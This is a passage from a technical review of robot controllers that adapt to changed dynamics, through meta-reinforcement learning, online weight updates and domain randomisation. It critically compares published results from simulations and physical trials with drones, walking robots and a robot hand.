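The argument for scale is that a network trained on 30 tasks can learn to recognise each one and store a response, but with millions of tasks it is simpler to learn a procedure that works out what the current task requires. Such a procedure might work on tasks outside the training set. A wider prior also covers more of the situations the controller might meet. LocoFormer, discussed in the section on physical robots, applies this reasoning to walking machines.

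DeepMind's Adaptive Agent provides the strongest evidence for this view outside robotics. It combines a large transformer with a VariBAD-style belief and trains on a vast range of tasks in a simulated 3D world. According to Hoppmann and Scholz, it adapts to new tasks in that world about as quickly as people do. Adding distinct training tasks always raised its median score, and raised it more when the model or its memory also grew. Its 20th-percentile score improved too. With a small pool of tasks, however, larger models overfitted. A model with 256 million parameters also did worse than one with 23 million unless a smaller trained model guided the early part of its training.

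These gains may come from interpolating between training tasks, because new tasks in the same simulated world share its physics and rules. Results are weaker when the test tasks differ in kind. *Hierarchical Transformers are Efficient Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2024) trained agents on one set of robot-arm tasks and tested them on a separate set. Its method, which compares whole episodes as well as steps within them, did better than TrMRL, but the paper still describes generalisation to distinct tasks as a challenge for the field.

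These failures come from small experiments, so they are weak evidence of what a wide prior can do. MetaSTAR's benchmarks, for example, had only 30 training tasks each. The large experiments, meanwhile, did not test controllers outside their training range. A better test would train a large model on a very wide range of dynamics with one region of mass or friction left out, then test it in that region. The results would need to be compared with those of a controller that simply applies the nearest trained response, since such a controller would have roughly matched the scores of TrMRL and MetaSTAR on target speeds.

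## Experiments on controllers that keep learning after deployment

A controller with fixed weights can respond to unfamiliar dynamics only in ways its training produced, but one that keeps updating its weights may learn new responses. In experiments, controllers adapt fastest when they learn from prediction errors over their last few steps. Learning from reward takes thousands of steps and can stall completely. A controller that learns from its own motion can also become unstable as it adapts.

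### What changes, and in response to what

Some methods update the whole policy, some update a dynamics model that a planner uses, and some update only the last layer of a network. A method that changes fewer weights needs less data but can correct fewer kinds of error.

How a controller adapts also depends on the signal it learns from. Without noise, one prediction error is enough to correct the estimate of b. The reward measures only how far the cart ended up from its target, so a controller that learns from reward has to try other commands and compare the results. But better predictions help only if the controller has a way to turn them into better commands.

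### MAML

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced MAML, which trains a network's starting weights so that a little further learning achieves a lot. If θ stands for the starting weights, L for the loss on a task (minus the return, in control) and α for the step size, one update on that task gives

θ' = θ − α ∇L(θ)

Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss at θ', summed over many tasks. This optimizes θ as a starting point for learning, which may differ from the best policy to run without learning.

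In the cart example, suppose the loss is the squared distance after one step from distance 1, α is 0.2, and the training set is two carts with b = 0.5 and b = 1.5. The best gain without an update is k = 0.8, while the best starting gain when one update follows is k = 1.87. The table gives the factor by which each step multiplies the distance.

| Motor gain b | k = 0.8 | k = 0.8, after one update | k = 1.87 | k = 1.87, after one update |
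|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 1.5 | −0.20 | −0.02 | −1.80 | −0.18 |
| 2.5 (out of range) | −1.00 | 1.50 | −3.67 | 5.50 |

One update almost fully corrects the gain for the strong cart but barely changes it for the weak one, so MAML picks an initial gain that suits the weak cart. This leaves the strong cart unstable until the controller updates. At b = 2.5, the first update makes control worse and each further update multiplies the factor by −1.5, so learning diverges even though a gain of 0.4 would control the cart perfectly. A smaller step size would prevent this, but no cart in the training range needed one.

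Finn and colleagues changed the target speed or direction of simulated running robots, but not their dynamics. The policies performed well after two or three updates. Each update needed 20 runs of 200 steps, or 40 runs for the four-legged robot that had to run forwards or backwards. At 50 steps a second, 20 runs would take 80 seconds. If the robot's body had changed instead of its goal, it would have had to complete all these runs with a policy that no longer suited it.

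### Adapting a model from the last few steps

Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, applied MAML to a dynamics model, which can learn from prediction error at every step. Their main method, GrBAL, repeats three operations:

1. It starts from the meta-learned weights and takes one gradient step towards a better fit to the last M steps of motion.
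2. A planner tries out many short command sequences in the updated model and chooses a command from those with high predicted reward.
3. The robot executes the command, and GrBAL discards the updated weights before the next step.

Training follows the same pattern: it takes a stretch of recorded motion, updates the model on the first M steps, and scores its predictions on the next K. The method needs no labels for when or how the dynamics changed, but it assumes that they stay constant within each short stretch. Because the weights return to the same starting point, a bad update affects only one command, but the model also never learns more about a new condition than it can from M steps.

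Some simulated tests disabled a joint on HalfCheetah or a leg on the four-legged Ant. The failure either happened partway through a run or affected a joint or leg that had always worked in training. Other tests used steep hills and a pier of floating blocks. GrBAL generally did best among methods trained on the same amount of data. It beat an ordinary model that took the same kind of gradient step during the test, so the meta-learned starting point mattered as well as the updating. On the pier, and when Ant lost the use of a leg mid-run, it also beat a model trained on unlimited data from the test environment. These results are more encouraging than those of the estimators that Xu and colleagues tested with a dead motor. However, GrBAL had been trained with disabled joints and legs, and only some of the tests disabled one that had always worked in training.

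GrBAL used the equivalent of 1.5 to 3 hours of experience, while the methods that learned directly from reward used about two days. These durations differ by a factor of 16 to 32, although the paper describes the reduction as thousandfold. MAML policies, which had the larger amount of experience, did better than GrBAL on the crippled Ant.

Nagabandi and colleagues also tested a small six-legged robot. They trained only on data from random driving, with 30 minutes each on carpet, styrofoam and turf. Updating made almost no difference on these familiar surfaces, where the penalty for straying from the path averaged 4.23 with GrBAL and 4.24 with an ordinary fixed model. GrBAL clearly did better when the robot lost a leg, climbed a slope, pulled a load or received a miscalibrated estimate of its own orientation. An external computer did the planning and sent ten commands a second, which is slow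 for a robot that has to catch its balance.

### Do gradient methods generalise best?

A meta-learning method is consistent if it eventually finds the best solution to any test task, given unlimited data from that task. Researchers usually count MAML as consistent because gradient descent can keep improving the policy. RL² and VariBAD lack this guarantee because their weights are fixed and may not process an unfamiliar history correctly. Researchers therefore expected MAML to generalise best outside its training range.

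Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested this expectation with a large but finite amount of data. Their consistency score compares a meta-trained network that continues learning on new tasks with a similar network that learns them from scratch:

score = (R(adapted) − R(untrained)) / (R(scratch) − R(untrained))

where R is the return. A score of 1 means that the meta-trained network ended up as good as the one trained from scratch, and 0 means that it did no better than an untrained network.

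The tests covered running to a goal in an unfamiliar part of a circle, running at unfamiliar speeds, switching from a target speed to running as far as possible, and switching between HalfCheetah and Ant. In one version of the experiment, each network learned a single new task. In the other, it continued meta-training on many new tasks and was then tested on others. For the results in the table below, all three methods update their weights.

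| Change | MAML, one task | RL², one task | VariBAD, one task | MAML, many tasks | RL², many tasks | VariBAD, many tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal position | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Goal position, sparse reward | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.29 | −0.02 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Target speed | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.05 |
| Speed to direction | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
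| HalfCheetah and Ant | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.66 |

With fixed weights, RL² and VariBAD scored between −0.49 and 0.27 on single new tasks, which supports the expectation that updating helps. But updating also helped VariBAD, which matched or beat MAML on four of the five single-task tests when all its weights kept learning. With many new tasks, MAML came last on four of the five tests. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the memory-based networks benefit from varied data because they learn to tell the new tasks apart.

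Poor exploration explains MAML's worst result. In the sparse-reward test, the agent earned nothing unless it came close to the goal. After training on goals to the left, for instance, MAML explored only a narrow area in that direction and never earned a reward when the goal was on the right. Every gradient was therefore zero, and the policy did not change throughout adaptation. The network that never pulled lever B in the previous section got stuck for the same reason. VariBAD sometimes avoided this problem because its other networks kept learning to predict transitions and returns. Their changing outputs altered the robot's path, which occasionally reached the new goal by chance.

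The comparison is limited as evidence about changed dynamics, because only the switch between HalfCheetah and Ant changes the dynamics, and it replaces the whole body. Each score is also relative to the method's own baseline, so a higher score does not necessarily mean a higher return. The single-task tests allowed 2 to 10 million steps of learning, which would take 11 to 56 hours at 50 commands a second. Learning at that speed might fit a controller to a new machine, but it is too slow to keep the machine from falling.

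### Updating only the last layer

Yoshimura and Tanaka (2026), in *Online Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Echo State Networks for Non-Stationary Dynamics*, use an echo state network, a recurrent network whose internal connections are random and fixed. They update only its last layer, the readout, within the control loop. The readout predicts the robot's next state, and the policy receives this prediction along with the current state.

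If h is the network's internal state and W the readout, the prediction is W h. Recursive least squares updates W at every step to minimise

Σ over past steps i of λ^(t−i) · (prediction error at step i)²

where λ, slightly below 1, discounts older errors. The prediction is linear in W, so the update needs no gradient calculation through a deep network. A complete control step took 0.27 milliseconds, compared with 0.61 for PAD, a method that updates by backpropagation. The policy itself trains in advance on normal dynamics and stays fixed in the test.

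One test applied an oscillating wind to a cart balancing a pole. The table gives average rewards over ten trials, where 1,000 is perfect.

| Wind strength | Readout starts at zero | Pre-trained readout | Domain randomisation | RMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 930 | 1000 | 542 | 459 |
| 8.5 | 402 | 810 | 502 | 141 |
| 9.0 | 183 | 831 | 461 | 85 |
| 9.5 | 96 | 98 | 232 | 70 |

From a strength of 8.5 upwards, domain randomisation beat the echo state version that started from zero, which the paper presents as its main method. At 9.5 it beat both echo state versions. The pre-trained version was also erratic, with a standard deviation of 380 at strength 8.5. These results contradict the paper's claim that both versions stay close to optimal across the whole range.

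In the other test, the friction under HalfCheetah jumped at step 500 to as much as ten times its normal value. With a tenfold jump, the echo state version that started from zero scored 3777, domain randomisation 3164 and an ordinary policy 3054. Without a jump, the ordinary policy scored 6541 and the echo state version 5046. If the runs last 1,000 steps and reward accumulates evenly before the jump, the echo state version earned reward at about half its earlier rate after the jump, domain randomisation at about 40 per cent of its earlier rate, and the ordinary policy earned no further reward. This supports the method under extreme friction, but it doesn't isolate the effect of updating, because the comparison has no version with a frozen readout.

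### Making the machine match the model

*World Models as Reference Trajectories for Rapid Motor Adaptation* (Stein Brito and McNamee, 2025) introduces Reflexive World Models (RWM), a method that makes the machine match the model instead of the usual approach of training the model to match the machine. RWM trains the policy and the model on normal dynamics, then freezes both. At each step, the model predicts what the policy's command would have achieved on the original machine, and a small additional network learns to correct the command so that the real machine produces the same result.

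Suppose the cart's policy uses k = 1 and its model assumes b = 1. The model predicts that the cart will reach the target from distance 1. If b has fallen to 0.5, the cart stops halfway, and the correction grows until the total command is −2. The cart then moves as it originally did, without any new learning from reward.

In the main tests, each motor of a simulated two-legged walker gained or lost up to half its strength. RWM used a frozen policy and model taken from TD-MPC2, an established method that learns a model and plans with it. In a test where the motor strengths drifted continuously, RWM scored 360.6, TD-MPC2 311.7 and the fixed policy 233.4. A million steps of adaptation took 1.8 hours with RWM, while full TD-MPC2 training took 16.5 hours.

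Stein Brito and McNamee also trained a version of TD-MPC2 in advance on the same kind of motor changes. RWM still had a higher median normalised reward while the motors were disturbed, at 0.60 against 0.36, but this version of TD-MPC2 did better with normal motors.

These tests suit the method because a scaled command can undo a change in motor strength if the motor has spare capacity. The researchers added a penalty in training to keep the policy away from the motors' limits. No correction can reproduce the original motion if a motor is dead, and a heavy load may require a different gait. RWM also uses the old model to decide which way to change the command, so if the cart's motor is wired backwards, the correction pushes harder in the wrong direction.

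The paper's stability theorem does not guarantee stability in these cases. Its proof requires a command's weakest effect on the model's prediction to be larger than an upper bound on its strongest effect, which is impossible.

### Between memory and weights

*METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller whose memory consists of weights. At each time step, a single gradient update trains a small network inside the memory to predict one learned transformation of the latest observation from another. This update needs neither a reward target nor a separate dynamics model. The network's "fast" weights return to their starting values at the beginning of each episode, but a short summary of every finished episode remains available. The policy and all other weights stay fixed after training. METTA therefore does update weights after deployment, but it uses them as memory, much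 as RL² uses its hidden state.

On Meta-World, a collection of robot-arm tasks, METTA succeeded more than half the time on families of tasks missing from training. Najar and colleagues credit its adaptive memory, but in their ablation on ML10, one of the two collections with unseen families, switching off the fast updates made little difference. The updates mattered much more when the robot had to discover a hidden goal. In a pushing task, the version without them started far behind and had not caught up after 25 episodes. The dynamics did not change during any trial, and Najar and colleagues leave changing environments to future work.

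In *Discovering Adaptable Symbolic Algorithms from Scratch*, Kelly, Park and colleagues (2023) evolved short computer programs to use as controllers in place of neural networks, making random changes and keeping the programs that performed best. The programs could overwrite their own parameters while running. One program of fewer than 40 lines could keep a simulated four-legged robot from falling whichever leg went limp partway through a run, though the robot had trouble moving forward when it was the front-left leg. Each neural network in the comparison could handle the failure of at most one of the four legs.

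Leg failures were part of the programs' training, so this experiment tested rapid adaptation to familiar failures. Kelly and colleagues had to repeat the evolutionary search 20 times to get one program that walked smoothly and could handle the failure of any leg. On the simpler task of balancing a pole, the programs did better than LSTMs when the physics changed suddenly. When the physics changed continuously, the best LSTM did at least as well as the programs throughout, and better on a tilting track. Programs that evolved under constant physics failed to cope with either kind of change.

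### How updating can destabilise a machine

Suppose the cart's controller raises its gain whenever it is off target, in case the motor is weak. After each step it adds 0.1 · x² to k, starting from k = 1. Suppose also that b = 1 and a slight slope pushes the cart by 0.1 at every step. The cart settles 0.1/k from the target, so the error never disappears and the gain keeps rising. For the first 47 seconds, at 50 commands a second, control seems to improve as the distance shrinks from 0.1 to 0.05. Then k passes 2 and the cart starts to swing, which increases the error and raises the gain even faster.

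Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein made this problem famous in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985). The stability proofs for adaptive controllers at the time assumed that the model had the right structure. In the paper's example, the modeled machine is stable at any feedback gain, but the real one has additional fast dynamics that make it unstable above a gain of about 17. A constant disturbance, or a target signal oscillating at certain frequencies, can push the adapting gain past this limit.

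One remedy is a dead zone, which stops updates while the error is small. If the cart's controller ignores distances up to 0.15, a push of 0.1 no longer changes the gain. With a push of 0.2, the gain stops at 1.33, which is still safe. With a push above 0.3, the gain still passes 2. Another remedy is to limit the updated values. A cap of 1.5 on the gain keeps the cart stable under any constant push, but only while b stays below 1.33. Both remedies bring back a prior that can be wrong, because the designer has to assume how large disturbances can be to set a dead zone, and a range for b to set a cap.

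A third approach is to update only weights on which the predictions depend linearly, as with the echo state readout and with Neural-Fly on a physical drone. The squared prediction error then has no false minima, and the size of a safe step is easy to calculate. If the cart's estimate of b follows the gradient of half the squared error with a step size of 1, a command of −2 multiplies the error in the estimate by −3. Dividing the step by the square of the command prevents this growth. However, a stable estimate does not ensure stable control. The swings of the cart with a delayed motor still grew, even though its model was linear in b. Lee and colleagues also showed that regret keeps growing when a linear model has the wrong basis.

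### Noise and forgetting

Updates can do harm even when they remain stable, so it is worth comparing each controller with a frozen copy that does not update, including on dynamics that have not changed. In noisy conditions, a fast learner may do worse than the frozen copy because it fits the noise. The echo state controller for HalfCheetah uses λ = 0.95, so its effective memory is about 20 steps, yet it fits 500 weights for each predicted quantity. It also becomes more sensitive to errors in directions where recent motion supplies no information, by a factor of up to about 170 after 100 steps, so one bad reading can cause a large change. Yoshimura and Tanaka acknowledge that noise and outliers can disrupt the method and that nothing enforces stability.

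A controller that keeps learning can forget how to handle familiar conditions, which hurts its performance when those conditions return or if they never changed. Xiong and colleagues found that updating sometimes caused a dip in VariBAD's performance on familiar tasks, especially with sparse rewards. They suggest updating only after detecting unfamiliar conditions. In a simple test of RWM, a moving point veered in the opposite direction when a disturbance ended, because the correction was still in place. RWM never changes its original policy, so it can return to it by unlearning the correction. GrBAL prevents lasting forgetting by resetting its model at every step, but the model then has to relearn even a permanent fault each time from the last few steps.

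## Trials on physical robots

A physical robot differs from its simulator in ways that no experimenter programmed, such as stretching tendons, late measurements and turbulent air, so its controller always works with a somewhat wrong training prior. Controllers that adapt by memory and controllers that update their weights have both coped with such errors. The best measurements come from drones that correct a few weights in flight. Walking robots with long memories have recovered from much larger changes, but only in demonstrations that did not report failure rates.

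### A hand trained on ever wider ranges

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained a controller in simulation to turn and flip a Rubik's cube with one five-fingered robot hand. Ordinary software worked out the sequence of moves, and the controller had to carry them out without dropping the cube. The researchers, at OpenAI, matched the simulated cube only roughly to a real one. To make up for this, they randomised the properties of the cube and the hand, and let an algorithm called automatic domain randomisation choose the ranges:

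1. At the start, every parameter has a single value, based on measurements of the robot.
2. The algorithm picks one parameter, sets it to the lower or upper end of its current range, and draws the others at random.
3. It runs the policy in many such simulators and averages the number of successful moves.
4. If the average is above a set threshold, it moves that end of the range outwards. If the average is below a lower threshold, it moves that end inwards.

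The randomisation ranges grow only as fast as the policy learns to handle them. New policies trained on fixed ranges learned more slowly when those ranges were wider, which fits the earlier evidence that broad randomisation is hard to learn from.

Tests of the method covered two tasks, turning a plain block to a given orientation and manipulating the cube, with separate policies for each. The table gives the average number of successes, capped at 50, over ten trials on the robot or 500 in simulation.

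| Training ranges | Block, simulated | Block, robot | Cube, robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Chosen automatically, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Chosen automatically, much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 26.8 |

The first two block policies scored about the same in simulation, but one scored five times as high as the other on the robot. The simulated test drew its parameters from the hand-chosen ranges, so it could not show the benefit of training on wider ones. For the block, the automatic ranges were on average at least 1.6 times as wide as the hand-chosen ones.

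The evidence from the cube is weaker. With equal training, both policies did badly. The best policy trained for months on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience, so its high score reflects more training as well as wider ranges. It completed the full sequence of 43 moves in two of ten trials and at least half in six. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 3 to 56 per cent. These trials also used a cube with built-in sensors. With cameras alone, the hand never completed the full sequence.

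### What the hand's memory contributed

The policy was an LSTM that never received the parameter values, so it could adapt only through its memory. On the robot, Akkaya and colleagues put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand with a blanket, and poked it with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still completed several moves under each condition. But they did not count successes or compare the policy with one that had no memory. A policy that tolerated a wide range of conditions without adapting to them might have done as well.

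The researchers measured adaptation in simulation, in 10,000 trials of up to 50 cube flips each. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average and later ones about four. The researchers changed something after the tenth and thirtieth flips.

In one version they erased the policy's memory and left the dynamics alone. The next flip took longer, but the policy then regained its speed. This is the clearest evidence that the memory held useful information about the dynamics. The policy still rarely dropped the cube after losing its memory, so at that stage the information mainly made it faster.

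In another version, they kept the memory and drew new dynamics. The flips again slowed down and then sped up, but the policy dropped the cube more often than after a memory wipe. The researchers suggest that it was still acting as if the old dynamics applied. Selection may also contribute, because many trials with difficult dynamics had ended by the tenth flip, and drawing new parameters brought difficult dynamics back.

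When the researchers disabled a random joint during a trial, failures rose sharply and then became less frequent, but the policy never did as well as in trials where the joint was broken from the start. It may simply have had less experience with the broken joint. Its memory of the earlier dynamics may also have become too hard to change, as a Bayesian belief does after many observations.

The researchers also trained a small network to predict the cube's properties from the policy's memory. After a few seconds, it classified the cube as larger or smaller than average with over 80 per cent accuracy, but its accuracy for mass was only 50 to 60 per cent. Size probably matters more than mass for turning the cube's faces. Training on reward alone seems to have led the policy to store information useful for the task.

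### One controller for many bodies

The hand's controller learned to operate one body with varying properties, whereas *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025), from the company Skild AI, trained a single walking controller on about 100,000 different computer-generated robots. These had two or four legs, with or without wheels, and differed in joint order, mass, motor gains and joint limits. The controller did not receive any of these values.

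LocoFormer trains much as RL² does, with memory and reward carried across attempts. Each training episode gives the robot a random amount of practice time, when it can fall and restart as often as necessary, followed by a final attempt. Both the attempts and the practice time start short and get longer as training progresses.

The network is a transformer that divides its history into segments of 128 steps. Each layer reads the current segment and stored results from the previous one. Those results already contain information from further back, so each layer extends the memory by one segment. With six layers, the memory covers at most 896 steps, or about 18 seconds at 50 commands a second, compared with half a second for Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA). The network can read only about the last five seconds directly, and older information has to pass through several layers.

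Liu and colleagues tested the controller on simulations of ten commercial and research robots that it had not seen in training. Each robot had to move towards a random goal over rough ground in 1,000 environments. A score of 1 means the robot covered the whole distance. The table shows the average score and the scores for two unusual bipeds.

| Controller | Ten robots | Berkeley Humanoid | TRON1 |
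|---|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, at once | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| GRU, a type of recurrent network | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Short-memory transformer that receives the body's kinematics | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Specialist trained on the robot itself | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

TRON1 has no ankle joints and is hard to balance, so it gained the most from practice. In simulation, it fell in early attempts and gradually learned to stay up.

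No setting of the training parameters could reproduce the Berkeley Humanoid, because its hips tilt at two joints and each generated biped had at most one such tilt. LocoFormer still matched the specialist almost exactly. However, the structural mismatch was small, and the other eight or nine robots may have been well within the variety of the training set.

The comparisons don't isolate the benefit of a long memory. The short-memory controller could read only 64 steps, or 1.3 seconds, but it also received a description of the body. Such a description can hurt performance when the body is unfamiliar, as it did for the racing controller given the parameters of unusual cars. TRON1 also has a large effect on the average. Without it, the short-memory controller scores 0.86 and LocoFormer 0.97. The GRU was trained in the same way as LocoFormer and could in principle remember events for as long,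 so its low score is probably due to the difficulty of training on so many bodies.

In another simulated test, Liu and colleagues doubled the range of the randomised properties and measured how long generated robots stayed upright during a six-second run. All four kinds of robot stayed up longer when they had more time to adapt beforehand, and the controller kept improving over several seconds. The paper reports these results, from 50,000 episodes per setting, only as graphs. If each range doubled around the same centre, any one parameter would fall inside its training range in half the robots, but five parameters would all do so in only about 3 per cent. Most test robots were therefore probably outside the training range on some parameters and inside it on others. This is good evidence that a long history helps somewhat beyond the training range, although staying upright is an easier goal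 than walking where commanded.

### Locked knees, stilts and shortened legs

Liu and colleagues then ran the same controller, without further training, on four types of physical robot made by Unitree. Their changes to the robots went well beyond those tested in simulation.

| Change | What the robot did | Time to adapt |
|---|---|---|
| One knee locked on a four-legged robot | Tipped forwards, then shifted its weight and walked on three legs | 2 to 3 seconds |
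| Two-legged walking without ankle motors | Fell, then walked stably and withstood pushes | Third attempt |
| Wheels locked while rolling | Began to walk, and rolled again after the wheels unlocked | "Quickly" |
| Stilts attached to the legs | Took a few unsteady steps, then walked | Not given |
| Lower legs cut off | Stepped on the spot, then walked with large swings of the thighs | 7 to 8 seconds |

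Unlike these robots, which recovered, a two-legged walker in the simulated tests of RMA lost most of its performance after a motor died. Liu and colleagues report that training included no robots with three legs or with missing lower legs, and that the stilts made the legs much longer relative to the body than any in training.

Some of the changes may be closer to the training data than they look. A wheeled robot with locked wheels moves much like a legged robot, and the training set contained many legged robots. The controller may have matched the robot to a familiar kind of body and used the gait that suited it. That would still be useful, and it would support the argument for training on a very wide prior, but it wouldn't show that the controller can produce a new gait.

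The researchers also locked the knee through software, by making its motor hold a fixed angle, so the leg could still support weight. A burnt-out motor might instead leave the leg limp. That failure is closer to the one in the RMA test and may need a different response.

The time needed to adapt to the shortened legs is uncertain. Liu and colleagues give 7 to 8 seconds in their main text but "tens of seconds" in a caption. The controller can use at most 18 seconds of history. If adaptation took longer, the controller could not have combined evidence from the whole attempt and may have found a working gait partly by chance.

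The company that built the controller also wrote the paper, which describes the demonstrations without giving trial counts, failure rates or comparisons with other controllers. The demonstrations show that the recoveries are possible but not how often they happen. Training the controller took 500 times as much computing as training a specialist controller. Spread over 100,000 robots, this is a small amount for each, but someone who needs to control only one robot would have to use all of it for that robot. A version trained with less computing also showed signs of adaptation.

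### Correcting a few weights in the wind

A drone in strong wind has less to learn than a robot with a missing leg, because it only needs to know how hard the air is pushing it. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, estimate this force as

force = φ(x) · a

where x describes the drone's motion and motor commands, φ is a neural network that outputs a set of features, and a is a short list of coefficients. The network learns in advance how the force depends on the drone's motion, and then stays fixed. The coefficients describe the current wind, and the controller updates them in flight.

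The network learned from 12 minutes of flight in six steady winds of up to 6.1 m/s. A second network was trained to identify the wind from the first network's features, while the first was trained to make this impossible. This forced information about the wind into the coefficients. In flight, the controller updates the coefficients using both the error in the predicted force and the drone's distance from its intended path, then commands a force to oppose the predicted one.

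O'Connell and colleagues flew a 2.6 kg drone in a figure of eight in front of a wall of 1,296 fans. The table gives the drone's mean distance from the path, in centimetres, over six laps. INDI and L1 are established adaptive methods that estimate the force directly, without learned features.

| Wind (m/s) | Neural-Fly | Features learned on another drone | No learned features | INDI | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
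| 0 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| 4.2 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| 8.5 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 8.2 | 11.1 |
| 12.1 | 8.7 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.1 | 21.3 |
| Varying between 6.1 and 10.9 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 12.1 | 10.3 | 11.6 |

Neural-Fly had the lowest error throughout, even at twice the highest wind speed in its training data, but its advantage shrank as winds got further from that data. Its error was 37 per cent lower than INDI's at 4.2 m/s and 14 per cent lower at 12.1 m/s.

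The test in varying wind shows that the coefficients can follow dynamics that change during a flight, although training used only steady winds. The test was fairly narrow because each gust cycle took 6.28 seconds, the same as a lap, so the drone met the same wind at the same point of every lap.

O'Connell and colleagues also give a guarantee of exponential stability, which few learned controllers have. It means that a disturbance dies away at least as fast as some exponential curve. The guarantee allows for imperfect features and does not require the drone to keep making manoeuvres that provide information about every coefficient. Part of the protection comes from regularisation, which steadily pulls the coefficients back towards zero. On the cart whose gain crept upwards under a constant push, moving the gain 1 per cent of the way back to its starting value at each step would stop it at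 about 1.08, well short of instability.

A stable drone can still be inaccurate. A force that no combination of the learned features can represent leaves a lasting error, as a wrong basis did for Lee and colleagues. Poor measurements also reduce accuracy. In an outdoor flight using GPS, in wind of up to about 17 km/h (4.7 m/s), the mean error was 7.5 cm, about twice the error in similar wind indoors, where cameras tracked the drone.

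### Adapting the features as well

One response to wrong features is to adapt them too. Zhou, Tan and Tzoumas (2026), in *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control*, describe the unknown force as a weighted sum of 25 random waves of the form

cos(σ w · z + c)

where z describes the drone's motion and latest command, and w and c are random numbers that stay fixed. The bandwidth σ determines how sharply the force changes as the motion changes. At every step, the controller adjusts both the weights of the waves and σ to reduce the error in the predicted force.

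The policy is a neural network that receives these weights and σ as inputs and trains in simulation on random values of both. Its prior therefore covers force patterns rather than named quantities such as wind speed or payload, and one set of inputs can represent many causes. Training takes 50 seconds on one graphics card, and the policy stays fixed in flight.

The researchers tested a small Crazyflie drone in three changing conditions. In the first, it repeatedly passed 7 cm above a box, where air trapped beneath the rotors pushes it upwards. In the second, the wind varied between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s. In the third, it carried a swinging payload of 20 per cent of its mass. The table gives the root-mean-square position error in centimetres.

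| Condition | No updates | Weights only | Weights and σ | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing over a box | 14.41 | 6.92 | 6.41 | 7.12 |
| Varying wind | 10.78 | 9.76 | 8.80 | 9.39 |
| Swinging payload | 15.20 | 6.95 | 6.68 | 7.20 |

Updating the weights produced most of the improvement in two of the conditions. Adapting σ reduced the error by a further 4 to 10 per cent. Zhou and colleagues do not report the spread between flights, so it is hard to tell whether differences of less than a centimetre are reliable. The comparison without updates also exaggerates the benefit of adapting, because that policy was trained to expect accurate inputs but received uninformative ones. A policy trained to fly without any estimate would be a fairer comparison, as it would have been in the RMA robot trials.

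The method keeps its estimates within the ranges used in training, just as the cart's estimate of its motor gain was confined. Zhou and colleagues leave forces beyond those ranges to future work. They do not guarantee stability, and they warn that rapid changes could cause the bursts of instability known from adaptive control, although they saw none in their flights.

### Retuning an existing controller

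Engineers often want to keep a controller they already trust. Sanghvi, Folk and Taylor (2024), in *OCCAM*, leave the controller in place and adapt only its gains, the numbers that set how strongly it responds to errors. Every few seconds their method does the following:

1. A model predicts how well the robot would perform with many candidate gains, given its recent motion.
2. The robot uses the most promising gains for the next few seconds.
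3. The method compares the result with the prediction and corrects the last layer of the model.

The correction uses a Kalman filter. Like the cart controller's model, in which the motor gain drifts, the filter assumes change over time, but training sets its assumed rate of drift.

In simulation, Sanghvi and colleagues compared the full method, which updates its weights, with a version that read recent motion but kept its weights fixed. On a race car with mass, power and friction outside the training range, the full method crashed in 13 per cent of runs and the fixed version in 37 per cent. Inside the training range, the full method crashed in 4 per cent and the fixed version in 2 per cent. The results for a simulated drone reversed in the same way, but the differences were smaller. Updating the weights therefore helped when the prior was wrong and slightly worsened performance when it was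 right.

The clearest simulated result comes from tests with wind, a structural change that no training parameter could represent. In very gentle wind of up to 0.5 m/s, the average tracking error was under 7 cm for the full method, 10 cm for L1 adaptive control and 30 cm for the version with fixed weights.

The test on a physical drone was easier in one respect, because the model had also been trained on the test ranges. With 5 g added to the drone, about a fifth of its mass, OCCAM reduced the vertical error by 54 per cent compared with hand-tuned gains and by 17 per cent compared with L1 control. The drone also developed small, rapid oscillations towards the end of the trials. Sanghvi and colleagues think that the chosen gains had brought it close to instability. OCCAM chose gains mainly by tracking error and effort, which had not revealed this problem.

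### How far robot trials can be trusted

Such oscillations are one reason to test on hardware. Another is that methods may rank differently there. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, a controller with an RMA-style estimator had a larger error than the other competing methods, including a planner that used L1 estimates, in all four conditions. On the physical drone, it beat that planner in all three conditions. The disturbances differed between the two sets of tests, which may explain part of the change. Zhou and colleagues also had to cut the learning rate to a fifth of the value used in simulation, because real measurements were noisy and fast updates made the drone fly too aggressively.

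Even a result from a physical robot may no longer hold after the hardware changes. A policy from an earlier project had averaged 18.8 successes on the block test. Akkaya and colleagues later extended the rubber on the hand's fingertips, changed a pulley in the wrist and improved the tendons. When they repeated the test, the same policy averaged 4.0. The changes were intended as improvements, but the hand no longer matched the one the policy had learned to control.

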